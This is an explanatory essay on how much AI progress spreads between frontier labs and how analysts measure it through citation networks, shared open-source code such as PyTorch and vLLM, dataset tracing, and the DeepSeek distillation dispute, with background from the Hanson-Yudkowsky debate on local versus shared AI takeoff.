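# How Much Frontier AI Progress Flows Between Labs, and How It Is Measured

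## What it means for AI progress to be shared or to stay inside one lab

A few organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models. Each of these frontier labs invents some of what makes its models good and gets the rest from published papers, free software, public data, people hired from rivals, and other labs' models. People disagree about how much the labs borrow, partly because much of the borrowing isn't publicly visible and partly because they mean different things by it. The answer matters for forecasts, because the labs should stay fairly close together if most progress spreads quickly, but one could end up far ahead if most progress stays with the lab that made it.

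In late 2008, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks debating on a blog how machine intelligence would arrive. Their posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which would take weeks or hours and happen inside one project. An AI would become good enough at AI design to rewrite itself, each improvement would help it find the next, and that system would end up far more capable than any other. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and understood Yudkowsky to put it at over 10%.

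Yudkowsky had a technical reason for thinking that gains would stay inside one lab. The AI programs of 2008 had very little in common internally, and nobody bought ready-made learned knowledge to add to a new system. Even two programs with identical code, each encountering an apple for the first time, would store what they learned in formats that the other could not read. Programs with different designs would have even more trouble sharing what they learned. Code improvements were also hard to share, since a system can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to a system written differently. Yudkowsky allowed that a major new algorithm might be worth trading, but observed that few algorithms ever came into general use.

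To Hanson, this looked like a description of a young field. New technologies begin with many different designs and then converge, and once builders share standards, they can share improvements too. Loners who start from scratch rarely beat them. Hanson's cautionary example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s as part of a plan to make tools that would help it make better tools. The team was as well placed as any small group to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

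By the end of the debate, Hanson had narrowed his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how much of an AI's power comes from its basic architecture and how much from accumulated content, which many developers can build up together. Hanson thought that even if one project found twenty deep architectural insights in a row, each doubling its system's effectiveness, the total gain of 2<sup>20</sup>, about a millionfold, would be nowhere near enough to overtake the whole world. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights.

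Some fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed the book to see whose predictions had held up. It favors Yudkowsky on some points, including Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson had hopes for but that came to little. On whether AI systems can share what they have learned, it calls Hanson "the clear winner". The field has largely settled on the Transformer, a type of neural network, and an improvement to it in one system tends to help in others. People can even average the internal numbers of two related image generators and get a sensible blend of both.

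That is good evidence that progress can spread, but weaker evidence that it will, because a lab with perfectly compatible technology can still keep its own methods secret while reading its rivals' papers. Both debaters recognized this. Hanson listed information leaks and legal barriers to sharing among the things that decide how far a winner pulls ahead. When Yudkowsky said that the argument would still hold if the jump took two years, Hanson replied that an AI visible after one year would leave the world a year to destroy it, and Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years before. Incompatible designs no longer do much to keep progress local, but secrecy might, and so might a shortage of things that openness can't spread.

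### What goes into a model, and what can travel

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word fragment (a "token") with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It does this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Post-training further adjusts the weights on narrower material, such as good answers to questions or problems whose solutions a program can check. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international expert assessment, describes post-training as a growing focus of recent improvement.

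The work takes four inputs. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb puts it at six per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Inside Privacy, summarising the same assessment, puts the largest runs of 2025 at probably more than 10<sup>26</sup>, over 300 times as many. The other inputs are data, algorithms (the training procedures and knowledge of how best to use them) and engineering skill, which includes keeping thousands of chips busy on one job and working out why a run has gone wrong.

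These inputs differ greatly in how easily labs can share them. Algorithms and datasets are information, so any number of labs can use them at once, though a dataset's owner may keep it private. While one lab is using a chip, no other lab can. Economists call such goods rival, and Yudkowsky raised the same distinction in the debate when he contrasted a good design with computing power that one AI seizes and defends. Skill falls somewhere in between, because an engineer works for one employer at a time but can teach colleagues and takes a good deal of unwritten knowledge to the next job. Finished weights are unusual because they are as easy to copy as any other file but already contain the benefit of all the chips used to make them.

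In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, Ben Cottier examined what had held back other developers who wanted a model like GPT-3. The main obstacle was access to compute, followed by expertise. Data and algorithmic ideas were not serious bottlenecks, because data cost little by comparison and most of the ideas were public. Ideas still matter because they can substitute for chips. Cottier estimates that later published findings on how to balance a model's size against the amount of its training text cut the compute needed for a GPT-3 equivalent by roughly a factor of three. For that purpose, a lab that read the findings gained about as much as it would have from tripling its hardware, without paying for more chips.

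### The channels

Cottier distinguished four ways a developer can come to have what another developer already has. In open publication, the makers of a model, dataset, code or method release it or allow its release. In replication, a developer trains a new model from scratch with the same architecture as an existing one and nearly the same performance, which Cottier defined as a gap of no more than 2% on the same benchmarks. In incremental research, a developer makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same result independently.

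The categories overlap because the recipient's incremental research usually builds on work the source has published. The list includes multiple discovery, in which labs reach the same result independently, because outsiders can mistake it for a flow between labs.

Cottier tracked artifacts such as models, code and datasets, and set aside leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered up to then. A fuller list of the ways progress moves between labs would also include staff changing employers, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and theft.

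| Channel | What reaches the other lab | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Methods, code, data or weights | The release itself, but only some of its users |
| Replication | The design of a known model | The new model, if its maker announces it |
| Incremental research | A method, which the recipient then alters | Citations and other acknowledgements |
| Staff moves | Know-how, including knowledge of what failed | Job histories, but not what people passed on |
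| Distillation | A model's behaviour, by way of its outputs | Very little; the best evidence is in the source lab's usage logs |
| Theft | Weights, code or documents | Usually nothing until an investigation or a lawsuit |
| Multiple discovery | Nothing | Two similar results close together in time |

Each of these kinds of leak can also reveal that something works, which a lab that sells a product can hardly keep secret. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor in speeding up the development of similar models elsewhere. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but according to Cottier, they hadn't realized how useful such models were or how predictable the gains from making them larger were. A demonstration can convey much of this even if the lab releases no code.

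### Availability, use and dependence

People who argue about how much the labs share often switch between three quantities that can move in opposite directions. Availability is what an outsider could obtain. Use is what a lab actually adopts, and dependence is how much worse off the lab would be without it, which can be measured in months of delay, extra compute or lost performance.

Many papers are available but go unread. A lab may also use something heavily without depending on it much. For example, it might run a free software library in every experiment but be able to write its own replacement in two weeks. A lab can also depend heavily on something it uses only once. A single conference remark that a certain approach has finally started to work might save a rival a year of looking in the wrong place, but it wouldn't appear in any count of downloads or citations.

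Whether one lab can outrun the rest, and whether one lab's secrecy can slow the rest down, are both questions about dependence. Nobody ever observes it. Suppose that a lab reaches some capability in March with the help of a rival's paper and would otherwise have got there in September:

dependence = date without the paper − date with it = 6 months

The March date is on record, but the September date is counterfactual, so someone has to estimate it from similar cases, a model of how research proceeds, or the judgement of people who know the field.

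Cottier estimates that if the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it had never appeared, about six months would have passed before any other developer found either the capabilities or the laws, with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months. This is expert judgement, and the interval is too wide to show whether publication made a trivial difference or a large one, even in a single, well-documented case. The estimate also covers only the first other developer to make the discovery. The rest might have waited longer, depending on whether that developer published.

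A lab can depend heavily on its rivals as a group even if it depends very little on any one of them. If two labs publish the same method in the same month, a third loses nothing if one of the papers vanishes, but perhaps a great deal if both do. Whether a project could race ahead in isolation therefore depends on how it would fare if cut off from everyone else, while the effect of one lab's secrecy depends on what the others would miss if only that lab stopped sharing.

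### Reasoning models after o1

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a "reasoning model" that produces a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. OpenAI kept the details private, but other developers soon had reasoning models too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one called R1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 outperformed o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

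Some people were quick to attribute DeepSeek's progress to copying. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reported that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had proof. But AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) pointed out that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed any specific evidence. OpenAI also showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, which would have made the full reasoning hard to copy. In the same Entrepreneur article, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described a legitimate kind of borrowing, in which DeepSeek came up with new ideas and built them on top of other people's published work.

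Progress may also move between labs through hiring. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen, describes the lab coping with rivals' constant efforts to recruit its staff. However, the interview took place almost a year after R1 came out, and general facts about recruitment cannot link a particular model to a particular recruit. That would require knowing what the recruit told the new employer.

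Labs can also make similar advances independently, or nearly so. In February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method that it later used for R1. Its researchers were clearly already working in a similar direction. They may still have moved faster once o1 showed what the approach could achieve, and because OpenAI never published its training method, outsiders cannot check how similar the two methods are.

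The most informative testimony comes from people who tried to reproduce R1 or studied it closely. DeepSeek denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning examples. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the AI researcher Huan Sun finds the denial as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, cannot be completely sure the denial is true, but adds that other labs' replication attempts suggest DeepSeek's recipe works well enough without such examples. Their accounts leave open whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs, but make it unlikely that DeepSeek needed them to train R1.

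In the interview that Fortune quotes, Sacks went from claiming that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models to predicting that blocking distillation would slow such competitors down. The prediction could be wrong even if the claim is right, because a lab that lost access to the outputs might get about as far with its own reinforcement learning.

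## Papers and citations as a record of borrowed ideas

Researchers are supposed to cite other people's results when they build on them. This makes published papers the easiest channel to measure, because each citation is public and dated and names its source. Outsiders can count citations without access to any lab's internal information. Economists developed much of this method using patents, long before today's frontier labs existed.

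### How to build a citation network

Analysts first assign each paper to an organisation, using the affiliations its authors give. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, credited papers with authors at two companies to both. They also counted Google Brain and DeepMind separately. Google ran the two as largely separate AI labs until it merged them in 2023. Treating them as one company turns every citation between them into a self-citation, which reduces the measured flow between labs.

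Databases also have gaps. Cottier's team used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, but it returned so few works for OpenAI that they added 82 by hand. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, draws on the same catalogue and lists the authors' country as unknown for 39.3% of AI publications from 2024.

With the papers assigned, the analyst counts how often each lab cites each other lab. The simplest summary is the share of a lab's citations that go to somebody else:

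outside share = citations to other labs ÷ citations to all labs, including itself

This number needs a comparison with chance, because a lab that wrote most of the papers will cite itself often even if its researchers have no preference for their own work. If they picked papers at random, each lab would receive citations in proportion to its share of the papers available to cite. So the second measure is

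observed-to-expected ratio = citations to a lab ÷ (all citations × that lab's share of citable papers)

Suppose a lab makes 1,000 citations to frontier-lab papers, 400 of them to its own, and it wrote 20% of the papers it could cite. Its outside share is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%. If it chose papers at random, it would cite itself 200 times, so its self-citation ratio is 400 ÷ 200, or 2. Most of its citations are to other labs, even though it cites itself twice as often as it would by chance.

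The ratio's maximum depends on the lab's share of the papers. A lab that wrote 20% of them can score at most 5, by citing only itself, and a lab that wrote 90% can score at most about 1.1. Citations per available paper give a fairer comparison between labs of different sizes. If there are 500 citable papers in the example, the lab cites each of its own 100 papers four times on average and each of the other 400 papers 1.5 times, a preference of about 2.7 to 1 for its own papers.

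The share of a lab's citations that go to other labs depends partly on how many papers each lab publishes, and real labs differ enough in output for this to matter. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 969 papers on generative AI from Google DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic, adjusted for authorship. If these three labs cited one another's papers and their own at random, Google DeepMind's outside share would be about 12% and Anthropic's about 94%. Outside shares alone would then make Google DeepMind look closed and Anthropic look open, even though neither had a preference for its own papers or for other labs' papers.

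A random baseline for citations between labs also has to account for subject matter. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that computer vision papers cite their own subfield about 5.3 times as often as a random baseline would predict. The figure is 4.6 for language processing and 4.4 for web search and information retrieval. Two labs that both work on language models could therefore cite each other at several times the random rate only because they study the same thing.

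Economists have faced this problem with patent citations. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, tested whether inventors learn more from other inventors nearby. Patents tend to cite local patents, but industries cluster, so a chip patent from a region full of chip companies would often cite other local patents even if distance made no difference. They therefore compared the citations with a "control frequency" that reflected where related research was already concentrated. Citations still came disproportionately from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the cited patents, though this local bias faded over time.

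The same method would work for AI labs. For every paper that cites a DeepMind paper, an analyst could find another on the same topic, from the same month, that doesn't cite it. If OpenAI wrote a larger share of the citing papers than of the matched ones, shared subject matter would not explain the difference.

Even a well-controlled citation count captures only some kinds of learning. In *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen compared firms' patents with survey answers from the research labs behind them, which gave an independent account of what those labs had learned from public research. Citations reflected written knowledge but appeared to miss flows that were more private or came through contracts. Frontier labs have many flows of both kinds, including the knowledge academics bring when they join. Citations are also a poor measure of how much a paper depends on the work it cites. A paper may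 cite a rival's method because it outperformed it, or as background it didn't need, and each of those citations counts the same as one to the idea that made the work possible.

### What researchers have counted in AI

No study appears to have measured who cites whom among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their current rivals. Existing studies mostly count all the citations each company receives, or compare companies as a group with universities.

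Google accounts for much of the citation record. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) counts over 74,000 citations for Google, nearly 17,000 for Microsoft and just under 10,000 for Meta. Berkeley, the top university, has about 53,000. Without Google, the average number of citations to a company paper falls by more than half, so claims about the influence of "industry" research may largely be claims about Google. The totals also don't separate citations by competitors from those by academics or the company's own staff.

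*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring flow. It sorts about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences by who funded them and computes the same observed-to-expected ratio as above for each type of funding. By 2021, AI papers were citing industry-funded work more than its volume would predict. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for unfunded papers.

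They also report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% and 2% in the other two groups. These percentages are a less reliable guide than the medians. They match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, and it tends to grow more slowly than the number of papers, so the division favours the smallest group, here industry.

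The same study describes industry-funded research as increasingly insular, because about 2% more of its citations go to other industry-funded papers than the average across funding types. However, publicly funded and unfunded papers had an even stronger tendency to cite papers with the same funding status. The study also groups all companies together, so a Google paper that cites a Meta paper adds to industry's "insularity", even though it is evidence of an idea crossing between companies. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, the best-attended AI conference, because the database the researchers used did not cover it.

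The best evidence of ideas moving between particular companies comes from a different part of Cottier and colleagues' study. They took the ten largest language models with public documentation by June 2023, listed the techniques that such models use, and traced each technique to the earliest paper that introduced it. Then they read the models' papers to see which techniques each model used. Developers most often used Google's inventions, including the Transformer and LayerNorm, a method for stabilising training. They used OpenAI's inventions about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's.

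Adoption is much better evidence of use than citation is, since a developer that reports building a technique into its model has used it. But the tally groups adoptions only by inventor, so it doesn't separate Google's use of its own ideas from other companies' use of them. It also counts a minor adjustment the same as the Transformer. It does show that up to 2023 a few companies had published most of the identified techniques behind the largest documented models, and that rivals could pick them up from the papers.

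### Hanson's citation test

Citations might also reveal something about the kind of progress the labs are making. In March 2018 Hanson returned to his disagreement with Yudkowsky over big and small insights, this time framing it as a question of "lumpiness". By his account, one team is more likely to jump far ahead when more of the total gain arrives in a few big pieces. He cited a large literature on innovation to support his side, though he allowed exceptions such as nuclear weapons.

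Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence of lumpiness. This DeepMind program learned the board game Go without studying human games and outplayed earlier programs that had studied them. Hanson replied that one big advance should hardly change anyone's view of how the sizes of advances vary, just as one big earthquake shouldn't change a geologist's view of how earthquake sizes vary. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He then proposed a test that would use many advances.

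The test relies on a regularity in citation counts. When a paper's citations, *c*, are divided by the average for its discipline and year, *c*<sub>0</sub>, the results follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines. The curve is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of *c* ÷ *c*<sub>0</sub> forms a bell curve. The wider that bell curve, measured by σ, the more unequally citations are distributed. With σ = 1, the top 1% of papers receive about 9% of all citations, and with σ = 1.5 they receive about 20%. Hanson reasoned that if AI advances were unusually lumpy, AI's citations should be unusually unequal. He expected to find nothing unusual, though he thought there should be enough papers to tell even if only machine learning had become lumpy, and only in the previous five years.

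One objection, which Hanson added to his own post, is that citations may reflect an advance's rank rather than its size. The best result of the year might be twice as important as the second best in one field and fifty times as important in another. If researchers simply give the most citations to the best paper and somewhat fewer to the next, both fields will produce the same citation curve. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields. But the rank explanation also predicts similar curves across fields, so the curves can't settle the matter. That would take a separate measure of how big each advance was, and Hanson suggested looking at the value of patents alongside their citations.

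AI has something similar in its benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that AI research has relied on benchmarks to judge progress since the late 1980s, while other sciences rely more on peer review and citation. That makes a benchmark-based version of the test attractive, but it also weakens Hanson's original comparison, because a citation may not mean the same thing in AI as in, say, chemistry.

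Other objections concern what counts as a lump. *Lumpiness*, a wiki entry on Hanson's use of the term, asks why AI would have to be lumpier than other fields. Citations are very unequal in every field, so perhaps ordinary lumpiness is enough for one team to jump ahead. The entry also describes a case in which many small insights make little difference until the last one is added. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, where many improvements that each added nothing to the explosive yield together took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Others suggested that AI might behave this way once systems could improve themselves. Hanson answered that an advance which allows more self-improvement is just a larger lump, and that anyone who cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence is claiming that some such threshold has already been passed. This is a fair answer to people who rely on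 AlphaGo Zero, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the threshold lies ahead, since citations would look normal until AI reached it.

Several commenters said that companies might never publish their most important advances because they have money at stake, much as trading firms keep their best algorithms secret. Hanson replied that the people who saw recent progress as lumpy were pointing to published results, so there must be enough of them to test that view.

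Nobody appears to have run the comparison as Hanson specified it, to test whether citations are more skewed in AI than in other fields. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* reports that AI citations are highly skewed, with a few papers collecting thousands and others none, but Hanson expected that of every field. His answer about secrecy has also become less convincing since he gave it.

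### When labs stop publishing

Frontier labs now disclose much less about their main products than they once did. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models in 2025, of which companies built 87. The developers of several of the most resource-intensive models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did not disclose parameter counts, training dataset sizes or training times. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without training code and made the code open source for only four. A new model's technical report may therefore omit much of what a rival would want to copy, and any sign of what the developer copied from others. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also describes an industry that is withholding key information.

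The trend in research papers is less clear. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* finds some evidence that AI organisations published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. At the conferences that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, the share of papers funded by industry rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suspect that companies were moving to preprint servers and their own websites, which are quicker and cheaper, so some of the apparent decline may only reflect a change in where companies publish.

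The newest figures come from a preprint by the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues, reported by 许 (2026) in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. They looked at 317 AI start-ups that had been privately valued at over $1 billion and searched for papers and preprints up to 2025 with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. They found 2,077, and more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI's papers received nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

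These numbers understate what the companies make public, because the study counted only papers that the companies led and did not track blog posts or technical reports. It also did not cover Google or Meta, which are not start-ups. But the companies do have commercial reasons not to publish. In the same article, the researcher Nur Ahmed points out that drug companies can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist, calls Google's 2017 Transformer paper a cautionary tale. Google patented some aspects of the technology, but nobody pays Google for it.

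Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. Third-party papers are one of the few places where details of a closed model might still surface, so this control could remove evidence that would otherwise be available even when labs don't publish those details themselves.

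This is a serious problem for citation measures, because a fall in publishing looks like a fall in borrowing. Something similar has already happened with model size. Stanford HAI notes that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. Frontier labs had stopped reporting the number, so the flat trend doesn't show that models stopped growing, and training compute, which outsiders can estimate independently, kept rising. Nobody has a similar independent estimate for borrowed ideas.

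The earlier example shows how misleading the measures can be. The lab cited its own 100 papers 400 times and its rivals' 400 papers 600 times. Suppose the rivals publish half as much while the lab keeps choosing its references the same way.

| | Before | After rivals halve their output |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to itself | 400 | 400 |
| Citations to rivals | 600 | 300 |
| Outside share | 60% | 43% |
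| Self-citation ratio | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Citations per own paper ÷ citations per rival paper | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The outside share falls, as if the lab had become less inclined to cite outside work. The self-citation ratio also falls, as if the lab had become more open, because its own papers now make up a third of what there is to cite. Only the comparison per available paper correctly shows that its citing habits haven't changed. But the citations would be the same whether the ideas in the 200 missing papers stayed with the rivals, in which case real flow fell, or reached the lab through a new employee or a conversation.

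Citations are just as poor a measure when the borrowing lab publishes less. If a lab keeps publishing on safety but stops describing how it trains its best models, its references will show whose safety research it reads but little about whose training methods it uses. Even if labs became fully open again, the change would take time to appear in citations, which Gnewuch and Ruas find most often go to papers two years old. Labs that hold papers back for competitive reasons add to the delay. The outside share is undefined for a lab that publishes nothing, because the formula divides zero by zero, even though its researchers may be reading every paper their rivals release.

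## Shared code and shared datasets

A paper can explain a method in a few pages, but someone still has to write the software to run it on thousands of chips. When a company releases that software, its rivals can skip much of the work. Code is also easier to trace than ideas, because a public repository records who made each change and when. Datasets are much less well documented, and labs now buy some of their data privately.

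### The layers of software

Developers need several layers of software to train a large model and then to run it for users, a stage known as inference.

| Layer | What it does | Shared projects |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Carry out the most common calculations efficiently on a particular chip | FlashAttention, FlashInfer, DeepGEMM |
| Framework | Lets engineers define a neural network and works out how to adjust its weights | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX |
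| Large-scale training | Splits one model across many chips | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| Reinforcement learning | Runs a model's attempts at tasks and feeds the scores back into training | verl, slime, AReal |
| Inference engine | Handles many users' requests at once without wasting memory | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM |

PyTorch, which began at Meta, is the best known of these projects. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025), Soumith, who led the project for almost eight years, says that PyTorch has over 90% adoption in AI and that virtually every major AI company uses it in production. He is not a neutral observer, but Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, report that almost 70% of machine-learning papers with public code use PyTorch, and they list OpenAI among its users.

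Companies now also share tools for reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind o1 and R1. The SGLang project lists several free frameworks built around its engine, including slime. In June 2026 the developers of vLLM, a competing engine, announced vime, which connects slime's training code to vLLM. A lab starting this kind of training today can use free software, but it still has to supply the tasks and decide how to score the attempts.

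### Counting contributions

Researchers usually measure who builds a shared project by counting commits, or saved batches of changes, from each company's employees. Yue and Nagle counted them for the whole history of PyTorch up to 2024. They also counted issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can file.

| Affiliation | Commits | Share of commits | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
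| Meta | 88,001 | 71% | 53% |
| Other companies | 22,221 | 18% | 15% |
| Everyone else | 13,759 | 11% | 32% |

Meta therefore paid for most of the work on a tool that its competitors use for free. Estimates of its share depend on how researchers match contributors to employers. Yue and Nagle treat 71% as a minimum because some Meta employees may have used personal email addresses. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) put the share at 84% in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*. They also searched online for contributors' employers, and if someone had used both a company address and a private one, they credited the company with all of that person's commits. Their data covers only the main repository, up to September 2022.

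When Osborne and colleagues compared their automated labels with hand-checked ones, the automated method had found the right employer for 84% of commits to PyTorch, but for only 40% of commits to Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and adapting models. Checking one person by hand took up to ten minutes. Labels can also be wrong because people change jobs. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, thanks an engineer who helped test vLLM and lists him under the start-up Reflection AI, with a note that he did the work while at Meta. Without the note, an analyst who looked him up today would credit Reflection AI instead of Meta.

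The result also depends on the unit counted. Google made 85% of the commits to its own framework, TensorFlow, but contributed only 34% of the lines of code. Counts of people vary even more. Yue and Nagle found about 6,300 people who had committed code to PyTorch. Collier's *Co-Evolution* gives more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,000 organisations, and the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation* page lists 39,981 from 5,666. The larger totals probably include people who only reported a bug or joined a discussion.

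The Linux Foundation also tracks what it calls organization dependency, meaning the group of organisations whose people made at least 51% of the contributions. For PyTorch, that group is Meta alone by Yue and Nagle's commit counts. This is useful for judging what would happen to PyTorch if Meta withdrew, but it doesn't measure how much OpenAI or Anthropic depends on PyTorch.

Contributions to shared code are a poor guide to who uses it, because a lab could train all its models in PyTorch without contributing any code. In September 2022, Meta handed control of PyTorch to a foundation that it runs with other companies. The code was already free, so the change affected only who could decide its future. Yue and Nagle found that outside companies' participation rose by about 25%, but the lasting increase came from chip makers. Companies that used PyTorch in their own products or cloud services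 contributed no more than before. Yue and Nagle argue that chip makers have to write code linking PyTorch to their hardware, and Meta could previously have dropped support for it, whereas ordinary users could keep using the free code whatever Meta decided.

Commit counts also leave out contributions of money and equipment. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) puts the cost of automatically testing PyTorch at more than $1.5 million a month, with Meta and Amazon Web Services paying the most. Everyone who uses the code benefits from the tests, including companies that pay nothing towards them.

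### Dependencies and adoption times

Most public projects list the other software they need. Analysts can combine these lists into a dependency graph and see, for example, how many projects would be affected if one package disappeared. Version 0.27.0 of vLLM moved to new versions of PyTorch and Triton, a language for writing kernels. It also added support for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. That support includes DeepGEMM, a kernel library from DeepSeek, so code from one lab can help people run a competitor's model.

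The links in a dependency graph don't show how hard a package would be to replace. Luu's account of the vLLM tests better illustrates dependence in practice. A test could pass on Monday and fail on Wednesday because the build had automatically picked up a new version of FlashInfer. Updates to Transformers and other packages caused the same problem. The developers then pinned every package to a known version and updated them together from time to time, and such failures stopped being a recurring problem. They needed a working copy of FlashInfer but could manage for a while without the latest version. Similarly, if others stopped sharing improvements to PyTorch, a lab that already had it would probably lose little in the first months, and more as new chips came out.

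Analysts can also measure how long a publicly released method takes to reach someone else's code. DeepSeek released several of its internal libraries in late February 2025. By 19 March, *How we optimized vLLM for DeepSeek-R1* (Goin, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) had set out a plan for integrating them into vLLM and described improvements for DeepSeek's models that were already in place. *The Community Stories of vLLM and SGLang* (Ant Open Source, 2025) describes the two engines converging on many of the same techniques. One likely reason is that they share engineers. About 30% of SGLang's code contributors, 194 people, had also contributed code to vLLM. SGLang's core contributors include people from the AI lab xAI.

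These delays are becoming harder to interpret because developers sometimes cooperate before a launch. DeepSeek has promised to coordinate with open-source projects in advance so that its new models run well from the first day. The measured delay would then be zero, even if engineers had been exchanging code for weeks. Searching for a method by name can also mislead. In 2026 vLLM's developers deleted their original code for PagedAttention, the memory-saving technique they had founded the project on three years earlier. They had replaced it with newer code, so the deletion doesn't mean they had abandoned the underlying idea.

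When vLLM adopts a technique, it also becomes available to everyone, but the adoption doesn't show which frontier labs use it. Outsiders usually have to rely on the labs to disclose this.

### Private code

DeepSeek has described its use of shared code in unusual detail. It trains models with PyTorch and runs them on an engine based on vLLM, and it credits both projects with speeding up its work. The engine is a fork, a separate copy of vLLM that DeepSeek made more than a year before giving this account and then changed heavily to suit its own models and computing clusters. DeepSeek considered releasing the whole engine but decided against it, partly because outsiders would have had to rework it and partly because its small team had no time to maintain it. It offered to contribute individual features instead. Until it did so, a comparison of labs' public code would have included the standard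 version of vLLM but missed DeepSeek's changes.

When Yue and Nagle studied PyTorch, its public version was a copy of Meta's internal one, and only Meta employees could give a change final approval. A contributor told Osborne and colleagues that selected companies met privately with PyTorch's maintainers to discuss upcoming releases. Anything participants learned from one another in those meetings would not appear in the commit logs.

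Public repositories therefore show the minimum available to every lab, but the labs' own systems may be much better. The developers of vLLM report that a service using their engine ranked first among the 12 providers that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured on Qwen 3.5 397B, an open-weight model. All the improvements behind the result were in the public code or on their way into it. This is good evidence that a private engine isn't necessary for running open-weight models quickly. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's software, because outsiders can't run those companies' closed models on vLLM and compare. The result also doesn't cover training, where a lab's private tools may matter more.

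### Tracing datasets

Researchers find out who has reused a dataset by searching papers for its name and reading the documentation that comes with datasets and models. Many datasets have a "card", a page that describes the data's source, contents and licence terms. If a developer lists its sources there, an analyst can trace the data to whoever collected it.

Records of dataset use are incomplete even in ordinary science. *How are research data referenced* (2025) looked for references to datasets held in RADAR, a research data repository. It found 369 references in Google Scholar and 292 in DataCite Event Data, but most appeared in only one of the two. A third source had 37. Only 1.3% of the datasets had references from researchers who had not helped create them. Scientists generally want credit for their datasets, but an AI company may prefer to keep its training data secret.

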